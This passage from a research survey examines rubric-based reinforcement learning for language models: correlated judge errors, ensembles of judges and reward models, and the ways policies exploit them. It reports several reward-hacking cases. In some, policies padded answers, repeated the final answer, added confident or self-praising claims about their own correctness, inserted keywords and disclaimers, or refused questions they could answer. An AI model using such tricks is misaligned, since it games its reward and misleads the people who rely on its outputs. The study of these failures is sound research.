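| Rubrics as Rewards, science | 0.12 | 75.4% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| RubricBench (human-written) | 0.11 | 85.3% | 16.4% | 10.7% |

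The medical rubrics, which include the elbow example, had the most leftover agreement. Pairs with the least similar wording had about as much leftover agreement as the simulations, so similar wording somewhat predicts redundancy. But even in the medical rubrics, more than three-quarters of the similarly worded pairs showed no clear leftover agreement. Filtering out criteria for similar wording would therefore remove many whose verdicts don't duplicate each other, at least as far as one can tell from 48 responses.

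The test can also miss redundancy in larger groups of criteria. When it examines two of the four anatomical criteria in the elbow rubric, the other two still contribute to the estimate of quality. That estimate then partly reflects whether the response covers anatomy, so it accounts for some of the agreement that the test should count as redundancy.

Fitted quality is whatever best explains the judge's verdicts, which could include the judge's biases. In one simulation, Yazdani and colleagues added errors that made the judge lenient towards longer responses, then compared a reward based on fitted quality with a plain count of criteria met. Fitted quality produced training updates that were less like the error-free ones than the count did in all 19 combinations of dataset, policy and group size, although by only 1.2 points out of 100 on average. When the errors instead fell at random on 30%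 of the criteria, fitted quality did better in all 19, by an average of 5.1 points. The model can discount a few criteria that disagree with the rest, but it tends to count a bias that affects them all as quality.

### Three reasons why verdicts agree

Suppose that a judge marks 16 responses to the die puzzle on two criteria, "identifies all the excluded numbers" and "presents the steps in a logical order". It marks eight responses as meeting both and eight as meeting neither, so φ is 1. There are at least three possible explanations:

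- **Real quality.** Eight responses work through the problem carefully, and careful work tends to be both complete and well ordered.
- **A halo effect.** The judge sees the correct answer, forms a good impression of the response and marks both criteria as met without checking either properly.
- **A shared shortcut.** Eight responses use headings such as "Excluded Numbers" and "Calculation", and the judge accepts the headings as evidence for both criteria, even if there is little beneath them.

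Real quality, a halo effect and a shortcut all produce the same table of verdicts, so no statistic calculated from that table can tell them apart. The second criterion only adds weight if the cause is real quality, but it rewards the same mistake twice if the cause is a halo or a shortcut.

A halo is plausible when a judge marks all the criteria together, because it could form a view of the response early on and apply it throughout. Yang and colleagues' judge marks every criterion in a single request, and Yu and colleagues' judge returns all its marks in one record with a shared passage of reasoning. Yazdani and colleagues obtained a separate verdict for each response and criterion, and their correlations were low. But they used a different judge and different policies from Yang and colleagues, so this doesn't show that marking criteria separately reduces the halo. A direct test would have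 one judge mark the same responses twice, once with all the criteria together and once with each on its own. If the correlations were lower when the criteria were marked separately, the difference would be the halo caused by marking them together. Separate marking wouldn't remove the effect of any impression the judge forms afresh each time it reads the response.

Human graders can have the same problem. In Asthana and colleagues' benchmark, a single expert gave each response all five of its scores, so the expert's general impression of the response may have raised the correlations between them. But the experts' average scores also correlated at 0.80 with the share of pass/fail checks that a response passed. Those checks are narrower and more factual, which suggests that real differences in quality explain at least part of the agreement.

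When Yazdani and colleagues obtained three verdicts from the same judge on the same criterion and response, individual verdicts differed from the majority only 1.27% of the time on average. This consistency doesn't rule out a stable bias, since a biased judge would repeat the same errors. It also suggests that this judge makes few random errors, so near-duplicate criteria would have little noise to average out.

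Changing the responses is more informative. The minimal-edit method that Skalnes, Price and colleagues use to compare rubrics could show whether one feature affects several verdicts. An experimenter could add the heading "Excluded Numbers" to a response, with nothing beneath it, and have the judge mark the response again. If both verdicts changed to met, the heading would be a shortcut that satisfies both criteria. If neither changed, the experimenter could add the missing list of numbers instead and see whether the judge credits only the criterion that asks for it.

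## Does averaging over many judges or criteria remove what a policy can exploit?

Before checklist rewards became common, researchers tried to prevent gaming by scoring each response with several reward models and averaging the scores. More recent work does the same with judge models. Such an ensemble resembles a set of overlapping criteria, because all its members score the same quality. Averaging removes most of the error specific to one member, but not the mistakes that all the members make, which a policy tends to find during training.

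### Shared and separate error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the response's quality, an offset for the prompt, and an error that varies between responses. For example, a judge that is generous to every answer about medicine has a positive offset on medical prompts. The offset doesn't affect which response to a prompt scores highest, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's mean. Only the varying error can favour the wrong response. As with the error in a set of test items, part of it is shared by every judge and part is specific to each judge.

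Suppose that there are J judges, that each one's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two correlate at ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average:

Var(mean error) = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

As J grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches ρσ². That remainder is the variance of the shared part, which averaging can't reduce. Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the effective number of judges:

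J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The algebra is the same as in the Spearman-Brown formula, where correlation was desirable because it reflected the trait being measured. Here the correlation is between the judges' errors. With ρ = 0.3, ten judges reduce the error variance as much as 2.7 independent judges would. Thirty judges are equivalent to 3.1 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than 3.3.

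### Picking the highest-scoring response

The variance describes the error on a typical response, but optimisation favours responses with unusually high scores. The simplest kind of optimisation is best-of-K sampling, in which a model writes K responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. A response can get the highest score because it is good or because the judges overrate it, so that score will usually be too high.

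Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from the prompt offset, the expected overrating of the winner is at most

√(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the judges' mean error and log is the natural logarithm. They assume that large errors are no more common than they would be under a normal distribution. The proof is short. For any positive number λ, the exponential of λ times the largest of K errors can't exceed the sum of the exponentials of λ times each error. Taking expectations and logarithms shows that the largest error is on average at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. This is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives the bound.

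The table shows the bound for 64 responses when each judge's error has a variance of 1.

| Judges | Effective number if ρ = 0.3 | Bound if ρ = 0.3 | Bound if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.11 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.75 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 1.64 | 0.53 |
| No limit | 3.3 | 1.58 | 0 |

Ten independent judges cut the upper bound on the winner's average overrating by more than two-thirds, but ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.3 cut it by only about 40%. Adding another twenty correlated judges barely lowers it further. The bound is fairly loose. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, the average overrating never exceeded 56% of it.

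The formula also implies that enough extra search undoes the benefit of averaging. With one judge and 64 responses, the bound is 2.88. With ten judges at ρ = 0.3, it takes about 76,000 responses to reach the same bound. That is a large increase, but a reinforcement learning run generates a very large number of responses, and the policy carries what it learns on one prompt to the next.

Although averaging reduces the total error, it also increases the proportion that the judges share. With one judge and ρ = 0.3, shared error makes up 30% of the error variance. Averaging ten judges reduces the variance from 1 to 0.37, of which shared error is still 0.30, or 81%. If the errors are normal, about 81% of the winner's overrating will then come from mistakes that all ten judges make, and that an eleventh judge of the same kind would also make.

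### What carries over to criteria

The variance formula applies only to criteria that check the same requirement and split its weight equally, because verdicts on other requirements can't offset a mistake on that one. If a consistent judge scores exact duplicates, the correlation ρ is 1, and averaging any number of them gives the same variance as using one. Near-duplicates should have a ρ close to 1, while more varied checks of the requirement can have a lower ρ.

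The formula uses the correlation between errors on the same requirement, which can be calculated only if we know which verdicts were wrong. No published correlation between criteria can be used in it directly. For example, the low averages that Yazdani and colleagues found are correlations between verdicts, mostly on different requirements.

The best-of-K bound applies less well here because each criterion is marked either met or unmet. A judge can overrate a response on a criterion only if the response fails it, and the error is then the criterion's full weight. Suppose that 64 responses to the battery question all fail to send the child to hospital, but each has a 20% chance of passing each of ten checks for that instruction. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the highest-scoring response will most likely pass five checks and earn half the requirement's weight. If the mistakes are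 perfectly correlated, so that the judge wrongly passes a response on all ten checks or none, at least one response is almost certain to earn the full weight.

### Why training is harder to withstand than selection

In best-of-K sampling, the model that writes the responses doesn't change. If only one response in a hundred contains a trick that fools every judge, the trick stays rare however often the judges reward it. In training, each update makes the trick more likely, so a correlation measured before training soon underestimates the current one.

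An invented example shows how fast this can happen. Ten judges have separate errors with a variance of 1, and the only error they share is that a shortcut raises all ten scores by 3 points. The table shows what happens as the policy uses the shortcut more often.

| Responses that use the shortcut | Correlation between errors | Effective number of the ten judges | Average overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
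| 1% | 0.08 | 5.8 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |

Before training, the panel looks diverse because the shortcut is too rare to affect the correlation much. By the time half the responses use it, the ten judges are equivalent to little more than one independent judge. When every response uses it, the correlation falls to zero because the shared error no longer varies. The judges then look fully independent, although they overrate every response by 3 points. GRPO also stops rewarding the shortcut, since every response in the group has it, but training doesn't discourage it either.

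Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to a search that adapts to earlier scores, provided the errors stay within the same limits whatever the search has already tried. They say this doesn't cover training in which the policy and its errors change together, so the evidence for training has to come from experiments.

### Ensembles of reward models

The first experiments used reward models rather than rubrics and focused mainly on overoptimisation, in which pushing a reward higher improves quality at first and then lowers it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) studied this in an artificial setting, where a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. That model labelled pairs of responses, and much smaller reward models learned from the labels. In some runs the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate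 disagreement between human annotators.

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, and compared three ways to combine the scores: the plain average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-K sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three improved the final quality over a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, quality still peaked and then fell under the plain average, but it didn't fall under the other two rules.

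In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score rule and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality.

This setting favoured ensembles because the labels came from the same model that later measured quality, and the only errors the researchers added were random. The labels therefore had no systematic bias, such as a human preference for long answers, that could lead all five reward models to make the same mistake.

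Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

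The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about the responses that optimisation favoured, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. When two such models each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time on the summarisation and dialogue tasks.

These differences made the ensembles more robust. With the largest reward models and best-of-K sampling, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% when the scores of five models that differed only in fine-tuning were averaged, and 90% when the five differed from pretraining onwards. In reinforcement learning, quality also fell least often with ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards.

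Even so, several forms of gaming worked against every member of the ensemble. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of the responses in the preference data but roughly 50% of the policy's responses after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moved far from the reward models' training data, to responses where all the models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

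*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced separate reward models with one network that had several output layers. This reduced overoptimisation as much as a full ensemble did, while using less compute. The separate models were therefore probably not very different, which may be a further hint that ensemble members add little variety when they differ only in fine-tuning.

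Rubrics combine measurements of different qualities as well as repeated measurements of the same quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied a small case of this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They evaluated the model with a separate set of measures of language quality and diversity.

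Moskovitz and colleagues found that when a policy maximised either of two rewards alone, quality rose and then fell. They fitted a surface relating quality to both rewards, and quality peaked at different reward values on this surface than in the separate runs, so a safe limit for one reward depended on the other. They attribute this to the correlation between the rewards, but they didn't vary that correlation, and they fitted the surface to runs that each maximised only one reward. The result is better evidence that the limits interact than that correlation is the reason. Their remedy was to adjust the rewards' weights during training so that each reward stopped growing at its limit.

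More recent results with ensembles are also mixed. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, repeated much of Coste and colleagues' set-up with ensembles of four reward models that differed in their random seed. They compared these with one reward model trained with several internal sub-networks, which they then merged by averaging their parameters. The merged model generally led to higher quality than the ensembles under all three rules, although quality still peaked and then fell. The reward models in this comparison were weak. A single one picked the helpful response in only 44.6% of test pairs, which is worse than guessing, so the ranking might not hold for stronger models.

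### How far different models make the same mistakes

Judges can share many errors even when they come from different companies, which should make them differ more than copies of one model with different seeds. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer served as the reference. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the count above 2.6.

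The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the questions, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A simulation of nine equally accurate but independent judges predicted about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, which would almost never happen with independent judges. Kohli also tried methods that give more weight to the better judges, but they recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

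Other panels give similar numbers.

| Panel | Average correlation between errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
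| Six leading and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The last three rows come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which judges chose the better of two responses. The three leading models were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of leading models from different companies correlated about as strongly as those of several models from one company. Adjusting for each item's difficulty, measured by the small models' mistakes, made almost no difference on the main dataset.

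By contrast, the errors of a leading model and a small open model correlated at only 0.07, so mixing the two kinds produced the highest effective number of judges. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Adding weaker judges may therefore make a panel's errors more independent but its decisions less accurate.

For rubrics, the most relevant comparison is between using several prompts with one model and using several different models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used its panel to check product labels, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new prompt added much less than a new family. Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern on one dataset, but on another, two prompts for the same model led to slightly fewer shared errors than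 two different models did. Rewording a question can therefore change which mistakes a judge makes, but how much it helps depends on the task.

*RoPoLL* (2026) concludes from the same formula that the benefit levels off at two or three judges when errors correlate at 0.3 to 0.5. That puts the plateau slightly too early. At a correlation of 0.4, three judges count as 1.7 independent judges and nine count as 2.1, out of a possible 2.5, so judges after the third still help, but only a little for the extra judging they require.

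One reason not to apply these effective numbers directly to training is that they may exaggerate shared error. The reference answers contain mistakes too, and when a reference is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the reference looks exactly like shared error. In one of their simulations, this noise raised the estimated variance of the mean error from about 0.62 to 1.12. But when Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of their reference labels, the average correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23.

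The figures could also be too optimistic, because no policy was trying to exploit the judges. Even without such a policy, a low correlation can be misleading. Hossain and colleagues flipped the reference labels on 20% of response pairs, choosing pairs where judges with a strong position bias already favoured the response that the new label made wrong. The majority was then wrong on nearly all of those pairs, yet the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Averaging over all pairs of judges hid the mistakes because they were concentrated in part of the panel.

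### Selection with real judges

Afrin and Shihab also tested best-of-K selection with real reward models. In one audit, a panel of four reward models from three families was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. With 32 responses per prompt, the panel overrated the winner by 33% less than a single reward model did for one small language model, and by 46% less for another. The gap in quality between the winner and the best available response shrank by only 10% and 16%, respectively. A separate reward model measured quality, so its mistakes affect both results.

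A second audit used arithmetic problems and measured quality by whether the final answer was correct. It compared all 31 panels that could be formed from five reward models, using the same responses. On average, the full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also clearly reduced overrating. None of the more elaborate ways to combine the scores reliably beat the plain average at finding correct answers. However, the model that wrote the responses was very weak, and only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32 candidates.

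In both audits, averaging made the winning response's score more accurate, but the response itself was only slightly better. The responses came from models that weren't trained on the scores, so the audits can't show what happens when a policy is.

### Training against several judges

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy against a panel for long enough to see it fail. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved school mathematics problems. An evaluator read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" without seeing the right answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". When the policy served as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%.

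When training continued, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions turned into formulas with little connection to the problem. They repeated the final answer many times or included the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The benchmark has known answers, so the drop in accuracy can't be a reference judge's mistake.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from three other families. The reward became noticeably smoother, as one would expect if averaging removed the evaluators' separate errors. But training ended in the same late collapse. The policy again found solution templates that most evaluators accepted even though the answers were wrong.

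This result is more striking because the reward averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities, which gave the policy a strong incentive to satisfy all four evaluators. One firm "No" lowers an average of logarithms much more than an average of probabilities. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average probability is 0.68, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.29.

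Every evaluator answered the same question about the same text, so this is close to training on one criterion with four judges rather than on four varied checks. Small evaluators may also be unusually easy to fool with confident phrases. Still, the result shows that evaluators from different families can share weaknesses.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows how a policy can turn a shared error into a general rule. In 814 training runs, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters either answered factual questions or said "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. The judges had to be strict, because policies trained with lenient ones learned to answer everything.

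Strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist. The 750 training questions for one policy included twelve about such capitals that it already answered correctly, and one judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training on that judge's verdicts, the policy refused to answer 98% of the new questions about former states' capitals that it had previously answered correctly. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", 94% of its answers to those questions were right, so it hadn't forgotten the capitals. They confirmed that the rejections caused the refusals by using a more lenient judge's verdicts and changing only those on the twelve answers. The refusal rate was 5% when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected.

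A majority vote of five judges did little to help. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two policies trained on it refused to give 85% and 95% of the capitals they could name before training. The judges' errors overlapped. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too.

Refusing to answer fits the definition of gaming, even if it isn't an obvious trick, because the policy earned more reward by giving less useful responses. One policy refused between 62% and 95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted, so measuring the judges' errors before training would have greatly underestimated the damage.

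Some errors don't spread like this. Yue and Vance also built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions, but only 35–36% on new questions, which is what chance would produce. The policy had memorised individual exceptions and learned nothing it could use on new questions. Training with a grader that favoured long answers, by contrast, made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs.

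The harm an error does therefore depends partly on how many judges make it, but the error also has to follow a pattern that the policy can use on other prompts. Averaging helps against a pattern that misleads one judge, such as a liking for a certain phrase. It does little about lists, length or confident language if these mislead the whole panel, and these are also the features that a policy can most easily add to any response.

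Rentschler and Roberts prevented the collapse by showing the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of the training problems, which kept accuracy stable. With answers on 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. An evaluator that has the answer can reject a confident but wrong solution, so a template that works on the other problems sometimes fails. Adding three evaluators without the answer had not prevented the collapse.

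## How do policies exploit long rubrics?

Rentschler and Roberts put one question to several judges, but most rubric training puts many questions to one judge. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked this kind of training in enough detail to show which criteria a judge wrongly credits. Their rubrics come from RubricHub, like the two examined earlier, and average about 26 criteria each in a sample of 500. Their results show how policies exploit long rubrics with many overlapping criteria, but not whether minimal rubrics would do better, because they didn't train on shorter rubrics for comparison.

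### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with rewards from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with rewards from a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. The reference panel consisted of three models from different companies.

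Before training, each candidate judge marked responses to 1,000 prompts per subject, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the panel's majority. The table shows overclaims and misses, the opposite mistake, as percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Overclaims, medicine | Misses, medicine | Overclaims, science | Misses, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
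| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All seven candidates, including three not shown here, made more overclaims than misses. Most of their errors therefore raise the reward, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

To see whether it does, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. Their exploitation rate is

Σ w N J / Σ w N

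where w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Both sums run over the criteria for 300 test prompts. Suppose the judge newly credits item 1 of the battery rubric, which has a weight of 4, and item 4, which has a weight of 1. If the whole panel rejects only item 1, the rate is 4/5, or 80%.

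Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points when trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge.

In science the rate was already 63% at the start, so most of it reflects the weak judge's errors rather than what the policy learned later. The rate could also rise simply because real improvement slows. The policy writes new responses at each checkpoint, so some verdicts change by chance, and these changes make up a larger share of new credits when there are few real gains. But chance can't explain why the weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then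 slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, the same policy's score rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The medical policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.32 and stayed near that score.

The panel is only slightly better than the strong judge at matching human experts. On roughly 3,000 expert verdicts per subject, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a 100-point measure of agreement. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored just over 80, and the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the exploitation rate as a lower bound because it requires a unanimous panel. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models share many mistakes, so some of the 15–28% exploitation rate under the strong judge may be the panel's own error. The gap between the weak and strong judges is much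 harder to explain by panel error.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried marking each criterion in a separate request instead of marking them all in one. On the medical data, this changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points, which suggests but doesn't prove that marking the criteria together adds little error through a halo effect.

### Which mistakes could overlap catch?

The four runs produced 53,447 overclaims. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining the judge's mistake, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into categories.

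| Mistake | Share | Main forms |
|---|---|---|
| Compound criterion half met | 36.0% | The criterion requires two things and the response supplies one (32.9%) |
| Implied content credited as stated | 34.6% | The judge infers a claim that the response never makes (17.9%), or accepts a claim without the required reason or qualification (16.6%) |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | The judge accepts the right topic in place of the precise claim (21.1%) |

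The weak judge made about seven times as many overclaims as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly identical for both judges and barely changed during training. A better judge apparently makes fewer mistakes of the same kinds. Some of the similarity may come from the method, since the same two models described and sorted every case. The similarity also doesn't show that the two judges err on the same responses, which is what matters when one check is meant to back up another.

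Nobody has tested whether overlapping criteria would catch these mistakes. The answers below are inferences from the descriptions, with invented examples based on the battery rubric.

A judge may mark a compound criterion as met when the response warns against vomiting but omits the reason the criterion also requires. A near-duplicate with the same two parts invites the same mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues had already instructed their judges to credit a criterion only if the response met every part of it, so repeating the demand evidently isn't enough. A separate criterion for the reason would probably work, because the warning alone couldn't satisfy it. The original criterion could then require only the warning, which would split the requirement without adding redundancy.

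Responses that only imply the required content are harder to catch. Suppose the response tells the parent to act quickly, and the judge infers that this means going to hospital. A reworded criterion would prompt the same inference. The varied check proposed earlier might fail too, since a response that says only "act quickly" gives no reason to wait at home. A useful check would make the judge look for the explicit instruction, for example by asking it to quote the sentence that tells the parent to take the child to hospital.

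In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) measured how readily judges credit missing content. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had another model delete everything the criterion required, leaving general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. When the editing model deleted the general remarks instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. The edits may sometimes have left traces of the required content, so the true rates of credit for missing content could be lower than 82.0% and 69.8%. Even so, a judge that credits missing content on one criterion will probably also credit it on a paraphrase of that criterion.

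As part of their remedy, Fan and Yoon have a small model read only the response and answer multiple-choice questions about facts that the rubric requires. They discard any question the model can answer without the response, so the check suits specific facts better than common advice. Together with other changes, such as scoring separately whether the required content is present and whether it is supported, the check raised accuracy on a medical question benchmark by 6 to 20 percentage points over training with an ordinary judge. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the check alone.

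Adding a paraphrased criterion would also fail to catch loose matching. Item 3 of the battery rubric requires the response to explain that a lodged battery can burn the gullet within hours. A judge that accepts "swallowed batteries can be very dangerous" for item 3 would probably accept it for a reworded item 3. A small program that looks for a time in hours would reject that response, but a policy could learn to insert a number.

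Near-duplicate criteria would probably catch few of the judge's mistakes. More varied criteria can catch more, but only if they address the specific way the judge goes wrong.

### Which shortcuts policies find first

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added biases of their own. In each run, they trained a policy with 4 billion parameters on an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature. They tested four features on two sets of prompts, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

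The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps, before any gaming began. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in successful responses.

| Prompts | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Well-wishing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
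| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | A three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy was slower to find features that clashed with doing the task well. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern, but the policy found the features in the same order when Wang and colleagues varied the size of the bonus. Once the policy had found a feature, how fast it spread seemed to depend on how easy it was to write. The three-part format spread most slowly, and the untrained model could produce it on request only 66% of the time, against at least 95% for the others. Shortcuts that are easy to write and compatible with good work are also hard to exclude with a second criterion, because a rule against them would penalise some good responses.

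Self-praise took longest to appear, but it is especially dangerous for a long rubric because one claim can satisfy many criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a science run in which the policy first imitated responses written to satisfy the rubric and then trained on rubric rewards. By step 600, 75.2% of its responses mentioned the rubric or described their own correctness, structure or length. When the same judge re-marked those responses and was told to give such claims no credit, the run's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

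The new instructions may also have made the judge stricter overall. A second run, which used a different method before the rubric training, lost only 0.005, but it is a poor control because 1.7% of its responses needed re-marking. If most of the first run's loss was real, adding overlapping criteria would probably not have prevented it, because a response that claims to meet every requirement can fool a careless judge on both near-duplicate and varied checks.

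### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

A better judge can't correct faults in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses from the untrained model with those from the medical policy trained under the strong judge. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The responses also became nearly three times as long.

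The judges without the rubric weren't entirely neutral, because they were instructed to penalise padding and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. A reader who wanted thoroughness might be more forgiving. The loss in overall quality was also much smaller on HealthBench prompts, at 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

Mahmoud and colleagues traced a likely cause by sorting 12,956 criteria by what they check. Criteria that reward the presence of something carry 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carry 8.6%. The rest fit neither group.

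| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or layout | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids something forbidden | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
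| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can attach to almost any medical answer.

Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more of the presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the proportion of their claims that were false didn't rise. The policy seems to make more false claims mainly because its responses are longer, though these correlations come from a single training run and don't establish the cause. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal and attributes part of it to adding up the verdicts, since grouping the same criteria recovered a third of the loss.

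Overlapping criteria can't fill this gap in coverage. They can even worsen the imbalance if each paraphrase carries its own weight, because most of the existing criteria reward adding something to the response.

A rubric's criteria can also share a mistake that their writer made. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write rubrics for questions that couldn't be answered from the supplied evidence. One question called for a single percentage for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence included no prevention trials. Five of the resulting rubric's seven criteria, worth 80 of the 100 points, required a number, set its value or required a justification for it. An answer of "0.0%" scored 100, while an honest answer that no probability could be derived scored 36. The five criteria cover different features of the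 answer, as varied checks should, but they were all written on the assumption that a number exists.

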